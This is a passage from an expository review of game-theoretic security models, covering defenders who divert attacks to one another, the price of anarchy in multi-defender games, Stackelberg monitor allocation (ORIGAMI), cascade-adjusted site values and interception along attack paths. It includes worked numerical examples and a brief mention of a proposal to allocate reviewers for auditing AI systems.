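The equilibrium also assumes that the attacker cannot see how often each site invests. If the three sites could demonstrate their probabilities beforehand, they would make every attack unprofitable by investing very slightly more often than 0.90, 0.82 and 0.82, and the attacker would stay away. No site would cut back, because the attacker would then be certain to strike it. The total cost would fall from 30.8 to about 25.4. If the attacker could see which sites were protected at the time, randomising would be useless,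 and all three would invest permanently at a total cost of 30.

Visible defences can also make sites spend too much or too little. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models sites that each own one confidential document and pass copies through a network, possibly over many steps. The attacker sees every site's security level, breaks into one site and takes everything stored there. The security level is the probability that a break-in fails, and the cost of security rises with the square of that probability. Precise targeting costs the attacker more than striking at random, so the attacker spreads the risk of attack across sites to some extent.

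For networks that look the same from every site, de Witte and colleagues derive formulas for the equilibrium and for the best joint level. With ten sites and both cost parameters set to 1, these give the following security levels:

| Average number of documents held at each site | Equilibrium, random attack | Equilibrium, attacker who looks first | Best joint level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
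| 5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A site facing a random attack protects its own document from the one-in-ten chance of a direct strike and ignores the network. If the attacker instead observes each site's security before choosing a target, better security also diverts the attack to another site, so the sites invest more, and they invest too much if they share little. Diverting the attack helps less as sharing increases, because the attacker may find the same document at the next site, and it doesn't help at all if every site holds every document. Investment therefore collapses in the most closely connected networks, where a single break-in does the most harm. Chan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but they compared sites within one network rather than whole networks with one another.

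### Longer chains and simultaneous attacks

Chan and colleagues let an attack move only one step from where it enters. They argue that an attacker with no fixed target has little reason to plan a longer chain, which would be complicated, slow and costly. But a computer worm keeps spreading without anyone planning its route. The restriction matters less if protection does not block transfers, because longer chains then increase $H_i$, the harm from an attack that enters at $i$, and the same formulas still apply. The formulas fail if protection does block transfers, because each site's protection then also shelters the sites behind it.

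The limit of one attack at a time is partly for convenience, because an attacker who can strike any combination of $n$ sites has $2^n$ plans to choose from, which is more than a billion for 30 sites. The 2017 paper shows that you can describe the attacker's mixed strategy without listing every plan. For each site, it is enough to know the probability of each combination of strikes on that site and the sites that directly endanger it. The paper also sets out a version with several attackers, but does not solve it.

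The sites can behave very differently if the attacker can strike two of them at once. When protection cost 30 in the example, B and C never invested, because a single attack could not threaten all three sites enough to justify the expense. With two attacks, the attacker could strike each site with probability 0.6. If the damage from the two attacks added up, A would invest with probability 0.90 and B and C with probability 0.82, the same as when protection cost 10.

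### When protection blocks transfers

If protection stops some transferred attacks, a site invests when

$$y_i p_i L_i + (1-\alpha_i)\, r_i L_i > c_i$$

The second term is the transferred damage that protection would prevent. It shrinks as other sites invest, so each site's decision now depends on what its neighbours do, and sorting no longer solves the game.

The 2017 paper proves that one natural way of solving the game is unlikely to be efficient. The method takes each possible attacker strategy in turn and finds all the ways the sites could respond to it and to one another. It is probably inefficient because, even with the attacker's probabilities fixed, deciding whether a partial list of the sites' choices can be completed to an equilibrium is NP-complete. Kearns and Ortiz had proved the same for random attacks.

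The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make exactly one of the three variables in each clause true. Each variable becomes a site, which invests if the variable is true. Each clause becomes two sites, both exposed to the three sites for its variables. Going without protection is a best response for the first only if at least one of the three invests, and investing is a best response for the second only if at least two of them do not. Both conditions hold only when exactly one of the three invests, so completing the equilibrium solves the puzzle. This does not prove that finding a single equilibrium is hard, a question the paper leaves open.

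For networks shaped like a tree, in which each site receives transfers from at most one other, the paper gives an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium to any chosen tolerance. Electricity distribution networks and some supply chains have roughly this shape. The algorithm restricts all probabilities to a grid of values and starts at the tips of the branches. For each combination of values at a site, it records the best result the attacker can achieve further out along the branch. At the root, it picks the best entry and works back outwards to recover everyone's strategy. The bound on its running time is polynomial but grows with the eleventh power of the number of sites, so doubling the size of the network multiplies the bound by about 2,000. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński's algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of their game on any connected network, at least for simple cost functions,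 in time that grows with the fourth power.

For networks of any shape, the 2017 paper offers a faster method that is not guaranteed to succeed. It starts with no site investing and gives the attacker a mixed strategy that favours the more profitable targets without putting all the weight on the best one. Every site that would gain from protection then raises its probability of investing by 0.001, the attacker's probabilities adjust, and the process repeats until no site would gain from investing more. In simulations on a map of the Internet, this method reached a tolerance of 0.0004, on a scale where each player's payoffs run from 0 to 1. An earlier method could not get below 0.0009 in 10,000 rounds. Protection in those simulations typically cost about a thousandth of the possible loss, so a tolerance of 0.0009 is almost as large as the cost of protection and gives little indication of whether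 a site should buy it.

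## Many defenders, and attacks pushed from one to another

When an attacker can see the defences before choosing a target, protecting one site spares the others the damage that would have spread from it, but also diverts the attacker to one of them. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, credit the point about diverted attacks to a 1992 paper by de Meza and Gould.

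Both effects appear in the three-site example. With no defences, the attacker strikes A, where an attack does the most damage, and B expects to lose 20 from the spread. If A's owner buys protection, the attacker turns to B or C, which are equally attractive. B then has an even chance of being attacked directly, and its expected loss rises to 25. A's protection saves its owner 50 and leaves B and C each 5 worse off. If the transfer risk from A were 0.1 instead of 0.2, they would each be 15 worse off. At 0.25, the two effects would cancel out.

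### How defenders outbid one another

In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) begin with sites that cannot infect one another, so diversion is the only externality. They have the power grid in mind, where separate operators each run part of the system and choose their own security.

In their simplest game, each of $n$ defenders owns one site, which loses $L$ if an attack on it succeeds. Each defender chooses a coverage $x$ between 0 and 1 and pays $cx$, where $c$ is the price of full coverage. An attack succeeds if the site is uncovered at the time and fails otherwise. The attacker sees every site's coverage and attacks the site with the lowest coverage, choosing at random among ties.

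Suppose there are 20 defenders, the loss is 10, and full coverage costs 1. If nobody has any coverage, each defender has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.5. A defender who buys 1% coverage pays 0.01 and escapes the attack, because the other 19 sites are now easier targets. The other defenders can do the same, and once all of them have 1%, each can gain by buying 2%.

The same argument works at every level below full coverage. If all the sites have coverage $x$, each owner's expected loss is

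$$\frac{(1-x)L}{n}$$

Raising coverage by a small amount $\delta$ removes this entire loss and costs only $c\delta$, which the defender can make as small as it likes, so the increase is always worthwhile. Unequal coverage is not an equilibrium either, because the owner of any site above the minimum can save money by trimming coverage without becoming the target. Full coverage everywhere is therefore the only possible equilibrium. It is stable if $L$ is at least $c$, because a defender who cuts back is certain to attract the attack, so each 1% cut saves 1% of $c$ and adds 1% of $L$ to the expected loss.

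The 20 defenders therefore spend 20 in total to avert a single loss of 10. A joint planner would leave every site unprotected, because the total cost at a common coverage of $x$ is $20x + 10(1-x)$, which is lowest when $x$ is zero. Each site would bear an expected loss of 0.5 instead of paying 1 for protection. The price of anarchy is $20/10 = 2$, even though expected harm is zero when the defenders act separately and 10 under the joint plan.

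With ten or fewer defenders, full protection is also the best joint plan. With more than ten, the price of anarchy is $nc/L$, so 100 defenders would together spend ten times the loss they avert.

Merging owners does not necessarily help. If two defenders own ten of the 20 sites each, either can still escape the attack by raising coverage slightly at all ten, so they too end up spending 20. Only a single owner of all 20 would stop raising coverage this way. But because the attacker strikes only once, an owner of $k$ sites who leaves them all unprotected saves $kc$ and loses just one site, so full protection is stable only if $L$ is at least $kc$.

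The argument also holds only if the defenders make very small differences in coverage and the attacker notices them. If coverage could change only in steps of five percentage points, each step would cost 0.05. The bidding could then stop at 90%, because one more step would remove an expected loss of only 0.05, the same as its cost.

### When there is no equilibrium

If full protection costs more than the loss, the bidding never settles. Suppose full coverage costs 12 and the loss is still 10. As coverage approaches 100%, a defender does better to give up protection and accept the attack. The others can then cut their coverage to almost nothing, so the defender who gave up can exceed it at little cost, and the bidding starts again. Randomising does not help, because coverage is already a probability and the attacker responds to it. Lou and colleagues note that if the attacker moved at the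 same time as the defenders, there would always be an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

They therefore use the approximate equilibrium with the smallest tolerance as their prediction. Each site has coverage $L/c$, and the tolerance is

$$\frac{L(c-L)}{cn}$$

In the example, coverage is 0.83 and the tolerance is about 0.08, which is the most any defender can gain by changing strategy alone. Each defender spends 10 on average, as much as the loss from the attack, and the price of anarchy is about 20. If they all agreed to buy no protection, each would save more than 9.

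Ties, where the attacker is indifferent between sites, are harder to handle with several defenders. A model with one defender can fairly safely assume that the attacker chooses the site that suits the defender, but with several it is unclear whom the attacker should favour. Lou and colleagues give an example with two unprotected sites and a very low price of protection. If each owner assumes that ties break in its favour, each expects the attacker to strike the other site, so neither buys protection. This outcome is an equilibrium under that assumption, yet the attacker is certain to strike one of the sites, and its owner would have bought a little coverage had it known. A random choice between tied sites avoids the contradiction, because all the defenders then expect the same behaviour from the attacker.

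Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, use a more pessimistic rule, under which a defender who changes its coverage expects any resulting tie to go against it. Their defenders have fixed resources and do not pay for coverage. Attacks always succeed, so coverage only affects which site is attacked, and each defender ranks the sites by where it would prefer the attack to happen.

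This kind of game suits the situation that *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, by Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, describes, where agencies patrol the same area with different priorities. According to Song and colleagues, an equilibrium always exists if defenders can assign their resources to individual sites, but may not exist if one patrol covers several sites at once. In their example, four neighbourhoods form a two-by-two grid, with one agency patrolling along the rows and the other along the columns. One agency would prefer an attack on either of two diagonally opposite neighbourhoods, and the other on either of the remaining two. Wherever the attacker plans to strike, one of the agencies can shift its patrols to divert the attack to a neighbourhood where that agency minds it less. Song and colleagues prove that, with two defenders, an equilibrium exists if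 patrols can deliberately neglect sites along their route.

### When sites that escape attack also lose something

In the 20-defender game, the price of anarchy grows without limit as more defenders join. Lou and colleagues show that this happens only because a site that escapes the attack loses nothing. Suppose instead that every site, attacked or not, also loses 1 for other reasons, such as equipment faults.

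| Defenders | Cost acting separately | Cost under joint plan | Price of anarchy | The same three figures with a background loss of 1 per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 40, 30 and 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 200, 110 and 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 2,000, 1,010 and 2.0 |

With a background loss of $b$ per site, the price of anarchy approaches $1 + c/b$, which is 2 here, as the number of defenders grows. Lou and colleagues find this particularly surprising because the simpler game looks like a natural special case. The defenders still waste 10, 90 and 990 in the three rows, exactly as much money as before. The ratio stays bounded because the unavoidable losses, which appear in both the numerator and the denominator, also grow with the number of sites. The bound therefore limits waste only as a share of total cost.

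### Networks of 64 sites

Lou and colleagues then let damage spread from a successfully attacked site to each of its neighbours with a fixed *spread probability*, and from those neighbours onward in the same way. Protection can stop a direct attack on a site, but not damage that spreads from other sites.

Lou and colleagues simulated this on three types of generated network, each with 64 sites: a square grid, a network with links placed at random, and a *preferential attachment* network, in which well-connected sites attract more links and become hubs. They varied the spread probability and the number of defenders, from one owner of all 64 sites to 64 separate owners, and ran 40 samples for each setting. In the random and preferential attachment networks, they used software to divide the sites among the owners in a way that minimised links between different owners' sites. They expect real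 ownership to follow a similar pattern because it is efficient.

These games are too complex to solve with a formula, so the researchers searched for approximate equilibria. Each defender in turn switched to its best reply to the others' strategies. The researchers repeated this process from many random starting points and kept the strategies from which a defender could gain least by deviating. This method outperformed the alternatives they tested in trial games with at most five defenders and 20 sites.

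When links were weak, with spread probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3, a single owner would buy little protection. Dividing the sites among a few owners made almost no difference. As the number of owners grew further, they over-invested and total welfare fell sharply, reaching its lowest point with 64 owners. On a grid with a spread probability of 0.1, the best plan was to protect nothing, but 64 separate owners protected every site. Welfare began to fall with fewer owners on the grid than on the other two networks, which are easier to divide into nearly separate parts.

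When attacks were highly likely to spread between sites, the main problem was that owners invested too little in defence. This under-investment was worst with an intermediate number of owners, while 64 separate owners came close to the best joint plan. The pattern was the same on all three types of network.

An owner with several sites gains less from pushing an attack away, because the attacker may move to another of the owner's sites or to a nearby site from which the damage spreads back. In a model with four owners, Lou and colleagues found that the sites most in need of protection were central ones along the borders between owners, and that protecting them was not worthwhile for any owner.

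Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about random attacks when sites invest little. A site's incentive to invest depends on how well other sites shield it, whereas a planner would consider how many other sites it shields. The two differ most at *gatekeepers*, sites an infection must pass through to get from one part of the network to another.

When each owner has one site, owners again compete to divert the attack to others, because an attack that starts elsewhere might not reach them. This competition wastes money when the links between sites are weak. When the links are strong, a planner would also want a lot of protection, so competition brings investment closer to the level the planner would choose.

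Lou and colleagues also ran the simulations on parts of three real power networks. The results most resembled those for the generated grid, although the researchers had expected the other two types of generated network to be more realistic. Over-investment was more common than under-investment even at fairly high spread probabilities, but it appeared only when there were many owners. At most levels of decentralisation, the outcome was close to the best joint plan, and divided ownership did less harm in the power networks than in the grid. Some under-investment occurred, for example with four owners and a spread probability of 0.7.

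The power networks contain short chains of sites that branch off the main body. Most of the cost of defence fell on the site connecting a chain to the rest of the network, since damage has to pass through it to reach the others. This pattern weakened when chains were split between owners. The network layouts are real, but the spread probabilities are synthetic.

### Other models with both outcomes

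In *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016) study two sites, each with an asset worth 1. A site with security level $s$ stops an attack with probability $s/(1+s)$, so level 1 stops half of all attacks and level 2 stops two-thirds. An attack that gets in may spread to the other site, where it still has to overcome the defences. The attacker sees both security levels and attacks the site with the lower one.

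Unless a successful attack is certain to spread, neither site can settle on a fixed level of security, so each chooses its level at random. When attacks cannot spread and each unit of security costs 1, the levels range from 0 to 1 with an average of 2/3. The sites spend 4/3 between them, which reduces expected harm from 1 to 2/3. Spending and expected harm add up to 2, the same total as if they had bought no security and the attacker had destroyed both sites. The lowest total they could achieve together is 1, by buying no security and losing one site.

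Bachrach and colleagues call the price of anarchy unbounded, partly because they divide the best joint payoff by the equilibrium payoff, which is zero. Dividing the total cost in equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost instead gives 2 for two sites and $n$ for $n$ sites, the same linear growth that Lou and colleagues found.

As spread becomes more likely, the sites buy less security on average, since each gains less by pushing an attack onto a neighbour who may pass it back. If spread is certain, buying nothing is also an equilibrium, but it gives too little protection because the best joint level is then about 0.17 for each site.

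For Acemoglu and colleagues, a site's security level is the probability that it is immune, and an immune site also stops the infection from passing through. As in the document-sharing game, precise aim costs the attacker more. Putting probability $\varphi$ on a site costs the attacker

$$\frac{\theta}{2}\varphi^2$$

If an attacker can choose its target at no cost, two unconnected sites have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Each site tries to be more secure than the other, as in the game of Lou and colleagues, but they cannot settle at full protection because the last increments of security become infinitely expensive.

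Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in networks of interchangeable sites, the sites always under-invest in security if $\theta$ is at least 1. The attacker's cost of aiming precisely is then so high that it strikes almost at random, and extra security at one site diverts very little of the attack to others. Sites can over-invest only if this cost is lower. In the paper's example of two linked sites, the best joint security level is 0.63. The equations imply that the sites exceed this level if $\theta$ is below about 0.32, and the example uses $\theta = 1/12$.

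Acemoglu and colleagues show that when an attacker observes security before choosing a target, a site linking several parts of a network may invest less than it would against random attacks. Its lower security can draw the attacker towards a more distant part of the network, with more sites in between that might stop the infection.

In the document-sharing game, sites over-invest in security when they share little and under-invest when they share a lot. De Witte and colleagues find that this switch happens at a lower sharing probability in denser networks. In the earlier example of ten sites, it happens at about seven documents per site. In a ring, where each site has two neighbours, sites reach that level when a document crosses each link with probability 0.81. In a network where every site is linked to every other, a probability of 0.21 is enough. Sites therefore tend to over-invest in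 large rings and under-invest in large, fully connected networks. Calculations for a five-site star network, where one central site is linked to all the others, also showed over-investment at low sharing probabilities and under-investment at high ones.

### Why the results differ

| Work | What protection stops | Price of each further unit of protection | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Direct attacks | Constant | Exact and free |
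| Bachrach and colleagues | Direct and transferred attacks | Constant or rising | Exact and free |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Direct and transferred attacks | Rising without limit | More precise aim costs more |
| de Witte and colleagues | Direct attacks | Rising | More precise aim costs more |

All four models combine diversion with some form of spread. Stronger links between sites generally shift the balance towards under-investment, because a diverted attack is more likely to spread back to the site that diverted it, and each site's protection benefits the others more.

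The strength of the incentive to divert attacks depends on how precisely the attacker can choose a target. If precision is perfect and costless, a site with slightly better defences than the next one avoids the whole risk of a direct attack, but if precision is costly, the same advantage reduces the risk only slightly. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a cost because precise targeting requires detailed knowledge of each site's investments, so their model fits attackers who know the defences only roughly. Bachrach and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an attacker of a computer network can find out how secure a system is by running standard penetration-testing software.

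How much security counts as over-investment depends on how its cost is modelled. In the simpler games of Lou and colleagues, each unit costs the same, so the best joint plan is to protect either every site fully or none at all. With many sites, the best plan is to protect none, and any spending is over-investment. De Witte and colleagues assume that the first units cost almost nothing, so a planner always buys some. On a network that looks the same from every site, their planner gives each site equal security, which leaves the attacker with no preferred target. In large star networks, they find that equalising the attack probabilities works better than leaving one site unprotected as a decoy. Earlier work favoured decoys, and they attribute the difference mainly to the rising cost of security.

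Which sites invest also depends on the risks that protection covers, even when there is no attacker to divert. Leduc and Momot (2017), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, studied random failures and found that the best-connected sites invest if protection covers both a site's own risk and the risk from its neighbours, as a vaccine does. If protection covers only the site's own risk, as airport screening does, the least-connected sites invest and the best-connected do not.

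Lou and colleagues found that under-investment on strongly linked networks is worst when each defender owns several sites. The models of Bachrach, Acemoglu and de Witte and their colleagues cannot produce this pattern because each defender in them owns only one site.

### Taxing or subsidising protection

Security subsidies suit random attacks, but Bachrach and colleagues argue that a government should tax security instead when the attacker observes defences before choosing a target. Their second example suggests more caution about such a tax. It allows only three security levels (0, 1 and 2), and a successful attack on one site always spreads to the other, where it must still get past that site's defences.

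| Cost per level | Best joint choice for each site | Equilibrium choice for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.21 to 0.28 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.28 to 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.63 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Above 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

If each level of protection costs 0.18, the sites buy two levels, though one would be better for both. A tax of 0.10 per level raises the price to 0.28, just enough to make one level the only equilibrium. If each level costs 0.55, the sites may already be buying the right amount, and the same tax would raise the price to 0.65, so neither would buy any protection.

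## Placing a limited number of monitors on sites and routes

A single owner of all the sites rarely has enough monitors to guard every site at once. The usual model is the *Stackelberg security game*. The defender decides how often to guard each site, then draws each day's placement at random to match those frequencies. The attacker watches long enough to learn the frequencies, but cannot learn where the monitors will be on the day of the attack, and so strikes the site with the highest expected reward.

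*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) compares predictable placement to announcing one's move in advance in rock, paper, scissors, which guarantees a loss.

### Payoffs and the capacity limit

Each site has four payoffs, one for each player with and without a monitor there. Kiekintveld and colleagues give this example:

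| | Monitor at the site | No monitor at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the site has coverage $x$, a strike there is worth $30 - 40x$ to the attacker and $-20 + 25x$ to the defender. At a coverage of 0.75, the attacker expects to gain nothing from a strike, but the defender would still expect to lose 1.25 from one.

The payoffs depend only on which site the attacker strikes and whether that site has a monitor at the time. Monitors elsewhere make no difference to the result, so one number per site, its coverage, describes everything about the defender's plan that matters. With $m$ monitors and $n$ sites, the capacity limit is

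$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le m, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1$$

Working with coverage greatly reduces computation. Earlier methods had to list every possible placement of monitors, and ten monitors can be placed at 100 sites in about 17 trillion ways. Listing every placement was feasible at Los Angeles International Airport, where police had roughly 800 ways to assign dog teams to terminals, but not for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which had to choose among some 29,000 flights a day.

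### Raising coverage until the best targets tie

Kiekintveld and colleagues' fastest algorithm, called ORIGAMI, applies when a monitor always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It works as follows:

1. Rank the sites by how much the attacker would gain from striking them with no monitor present.
2. Raise coverage at the top site until striking it is worth no more than striking the second.
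3. Raise coverage at both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and continue down the list.
4. Stop when the monitors run out, or when a site with full coverage is still as attractive as any other.

The sites that end up tied for most attractive form the *attack set*. Sites outside it get no coverage, because the attacker already prefers other targets. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of sites.

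In the three-site example, suppose the defender has one perfect monitor, which stops any attack that enters where it stands, and the attacker wants to cause as much harm as possible. An attack on an unguarded site does expected harm of 90 at A and 50 at B or C. Coverage therefore goes to A first. At 0.444, a strike on A is worth 50, the same as a strike on B or C. The remaining 0.556 has to keep all three equal:

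$$90(1 - x_A) = 50(1 - x_B) = 50(1 - x_C), \qquad x_A + x_B + x_C = 1$$

The solution is a coverage of about 0.565 at A and 0.217 at each of B and C. Expected harm is then 39.1 wherever the attacker strikes. Of the final 0.556 of coverage, A receives 0.121, less than B or C, because each unit of coverage reduces expected harm by 90 at A but by only 50 at B or C.

A monitor fixed permanently at A would leave expected harm at 50, so randomising reduces it by 10.9. But randomising with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomising. A planner who ignored transfers would see three identical sites, cover each with probability one third, and predict expected harm of 33.3. The attacker would strike A, and expected harm would actually be 60.

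Only the attacker's payoffs determine these coverages. Suppose an attack entering at C caused the defender a loss of 500 instead of 50, while the attacker's payoffs stayed the same. The same coverages would still be best in the model, because the attacker is indifferent between C and the other two sites, and slightly more coverage at C would make the attacker choose one of the others. This plan would be dangerous in practice, because if the defender had slightly underestimated C's appeal, the attacker would strike there and the expected loss would be about 391.

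### From coverage to a daily schedule

The defender still has to turn coverage into placements. With one monitor, each site's coverage is the probability of sending the monitor there. With several, one method is to lay the coverages end to end along a line, then mark a random point between 0 and 1 and every point a whole unit further along. Each site whose segment contains a marked point gets a monitor. No site can get two, because no coverage exceeds 1.

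For coverages of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, this produces the coin toss from the first section, with monitors at A and B half the time and at B and C the other half.

The method assumes that any monitor can go to any site. Air marshals can't be assigned this freely, because a marshal who lands in Chicago has to leave from Chicago. A set of coverage levels can therefore add up correctly and still be impossible to schedule. Kiekintveld and colleagues deal with this by adding constraints to a slower version of their algorithm.

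### Folding spread into each site's value

The algorithm treats sites as independent, yet the three-site example has transfers from A. It works there because the figure of 90 already includes the damage that an attack on A would do at B and C. Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, turned this step into a general method. If $w_j$ is the loss at site $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the probability that an attack entering at $i$ affects $j$, the full value of an undefended site $i$ is

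$$V_i = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, w_j$$

The sum includes the site's own loss. Once the defender has these values, it can ignore the links between sites and solve the game with methods for independent sites.

Letchford and Vorobeychik calculate the probabilities from a cascade, the same link-by-link spread of damage that Lou and colleagues simulated. Suppose three sites are linked in a row, each with a loss of 100 if damaged, and each link passes damage on half the time. If the first attack always succeeds, an attack on either end site causes an expected loss of 100 + 50 + 25 = 175, and an attack on the middle site causes 100 + 50 + 50 = 200.

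For networks without loops, a short calculation gives exact values for every site. For other networks, Letchford and Vorobeychik simulate many cascades and average the results. For each cascade, they first decide which links will pass damage, which splits the network into separate pieces. Every site in a piece has the same loss, so they calculate it only once per piece. With 10,000 simulated cascades, they solved the problem for a map of 6,474 Internet networks in under an hour.

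The loss from ignoring links can grow in proportion to the number of sites. Suppose a hub has little value of its own, but damage there always spreads to 99 other sites, each worth 1, and the defender has one monitor. A planner who looks only at each site's own value leaves the hub unguarded and can lose 99. Guarding the hub would limit the loss to 1. In simulations on generated networks, Letchford and Vorobeychik's method did much better than one that ignored links. It also beat the simpler rule of protecting the best-connected sites first until the budget runs out.

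In one model, the defender pays for protection at each site instead of having a fixed number of monitors. As the price of protection rises, total spending increases at first but eventually falls to zero or nearly zero. In networks with hubs, including a network of payments among 66 US banks, spending peaked twice. At low prices the defender protects every site, so spending rises with the price. Spending then falls as the defender stops protecting the less important sites. The hubs are still worth protecting, so spending rises again until they also become too expensive.

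Earlier research had found that networks with hubs were especially vulnerable to targeted attacks. Letchford and Vorobeychik found almost no difference in vulnerability between these networks and randomly linked ones until protection became expensive, because the best defence concentrates on the hubs.

These methods require a fairly accurate map of the links between sites. Tests used maps with a 1% chance of error about each pair of sites. If a map shows 100 sites and 100 links, it shows 4,850 pairs as unlinked, so about 48 links would be missing. Errors at this rate left the defender much more exposed when links passed on damage with a probability of 0.5, but made little difference when the probability was 0.1.

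### When the shortcut fails

The method relies on the assumption that how far an attack spreads depends only on the defences at the site where it enters. Letchford and Vorobeychik justify this with the examples of airline baggage and computer networks whose defences face outwards, so that an intruder who gets in can move around easily. The assumption fails for vaccines and for computer networks with strong internal barriers.

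In the three-site example, suppose the monitor also stops damage that reaches its site from another. If the attacker strikes A while the monitor is at B, expected harm is then 70 instead of 90. With one monitor, the game is still easy to solve. The best coverage is 0.474 at A and 0.263 at each of B and C, which gives an expected harm of 36.8. Using the earlier coverages would raise expected harm only slightly in this example, to 39.1.

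The problem is harder with more monitors and more sites, because the harm from a strike on A depends on how often B has a monitor *on the days when A has none*. Coverage figures do not include that information, so two schedules with identical coverage can produce different amounts of harm. The defender therefore has to consider whole placements again instead of one number per site.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose auditing AI systems in this way. They would treat areas of use such as coding, medicine and law as the sites, and divide a limited supply of human and AI reviewers among them. They acknowledge a similar difficulty, which is that many AI tasks consist of connected steps, so it is unclear what should count as a separate site. They report no experiments and call for testbeds.

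### Attackers who have to travel

A smuggler or an intruder in a building cannot strike every site directly, so a monitor along the way can stop an attack aimed at another site. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) introduced the game of this kind that Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński solved by computer. Each site $i$ is worth $v_i$ to both its owner and the attacker. The owner chooses the probability $x_i$ of intercepting an attack at the site, at a cost of $x_i^2/2$. At the same time, the attacker chooses a target and a path to it.

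Bloch and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, as long as no two sites have the same value. If the attacker sometimes strikes site $k$ and sometimes continues through it to the next target, $i$, the two options must be equally good:

$$v_i(1 - x_i) = v_k$$

For the first target on a path, $v_i(1-x_i)$ equals the attacker's expected gain from the whole game.

Bloch and colleagues show that a new link can hurt the attacker, even though the attacker is free not to use it. In their example, site 1 is worth 0.25 and site 2 is worth 0.80. At first, the attacker can reach site 2 only through site 1. Then a direct link to site 2 opens.

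| | Site 2 reachable only through site 1 | Direct link added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks aimed at site 1 | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Interception probability at site 1 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Interception probability at site 2 | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Attacker's expected gain | 0.2428 | 0.2420 |

Bloch and colleagues report that the attacker's gain without the link is 0.2456, but their equations give 0.2428. The link still lowers the attacker's gain, though by less than their figure implies.

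Before the link opens, site 1 stops a few of the attacks headed for site 2. Afterwards every attack aimed at site 2 reaches it, so site 2's owner invests more. Site 2 becomes a slightly worse target, and the attacker turns to site 1 a little more often, so site 1's owner invests more too. The attacker would do better by promising never to use the link, but the defenders would have no reason to believe the promise. Bloch and colleagues compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse for everyone.

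Raising a target's value can also reduce the attacker's gain. If site 2's value rises from 0.80 to 0.85 in the original network, its owner invests enough to cut the attacker's gain from 0.2428 to 0.2413. On a line, this happens when the last target is worth more than twice as much as the one before it.

### One defender along the route

When sites have separate owners, no owner pays to stop attacks aimed at another. Bloch and colleagues therefore compare separate owners with a single defender who minimises the total cost. In their example, the attacker has to pass three sites in order, worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

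| | Interception at site 1 | Interception at site 2 | Interception at site 3 | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| One defender | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The single defender concentrates on site 1, which every attack has to pass through. Damage and defence costs total 0.42, compared with 0.49 when the sites have separate owners. But site 1's share rises from 0.12 to 0.21, because it now pays for defence that also protects the others. Bloch and colleagues note that the other sites may have to subsidise site 1 to get it to join such a scheme, although in some cases it gains without a subsidy.

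When a single defender protects a line of sites, adding a link that lets the attacker skip some of them leaves the attacker at least as well off as before. Strong defences at the front of the line are valuable because the attacker cannot avoid them, and the new link provides a way round. Bloch and colleagues prove this only for lines, where the single defender's problem is simple enough to analyse.

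### Dividing a budget between the entrance and the interior

*The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) shows when it is a mistake to spend the whole defence budget at the entrance to a line of systems. The paper uses an *attack graph*, a map of the systems that an intruder has to break into, one after another, to reach a final target. The defender divides a budget among the systems, and the attacker sees this allocation and takes the most damaging path. Every system breached along the way adds to the harm.

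Spending $s_i$ on system $i$ reduces the probability of a successful break-in from $p_i$ to

$$p_i\, e^{-\kappa_i s_i}$$

The parameter $\kappa_i$ measures how much protection each unit of money buys at location $i$. Money spent at the entrance reduces losses along the whole path, because an intruder who fails there gets no further, while money spent deeper inside reduces only the losses from that point on. If $\kappa$ is the same everywhere, the best plan for a single path is to spend everything at the entrance. Spending further in makes sense only if each unit of money buys more protection there than at the entrance.

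Suppose an entry system would lose 10 and an inner system 100, break-ins always succeed without protection, and money is three times as effective inside, with $\kappa$ equal to 1 at the entrance and 3 at the inner system. The best amount to spend on the inner system is

$$s_2 = \frac{1}{\kappa_2}\ln\frac{(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)L_2}{\kappa_1 L_1} = \frac{\ln 20}{3} \approx 1$$

The total budget does not appear in this formula. The defender spends the first unit on the inner system and any remainder on the entrance. With a budget of 3, this split reduces expected harm to 2.0, compared with 5.5 if the defender spends everything on the entrance.

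If the loss at the entry system would be 200 or more, the inner system should get nothing, however large the budget. Oruganti and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Every attack graph has a sufficient budget, and if the best plan at that budget spends nothing on a system behind the entrance, neither will the best plan at any larger budget. A security manager therefore cannot assume that an unfunded system should receive money once the budget grows.

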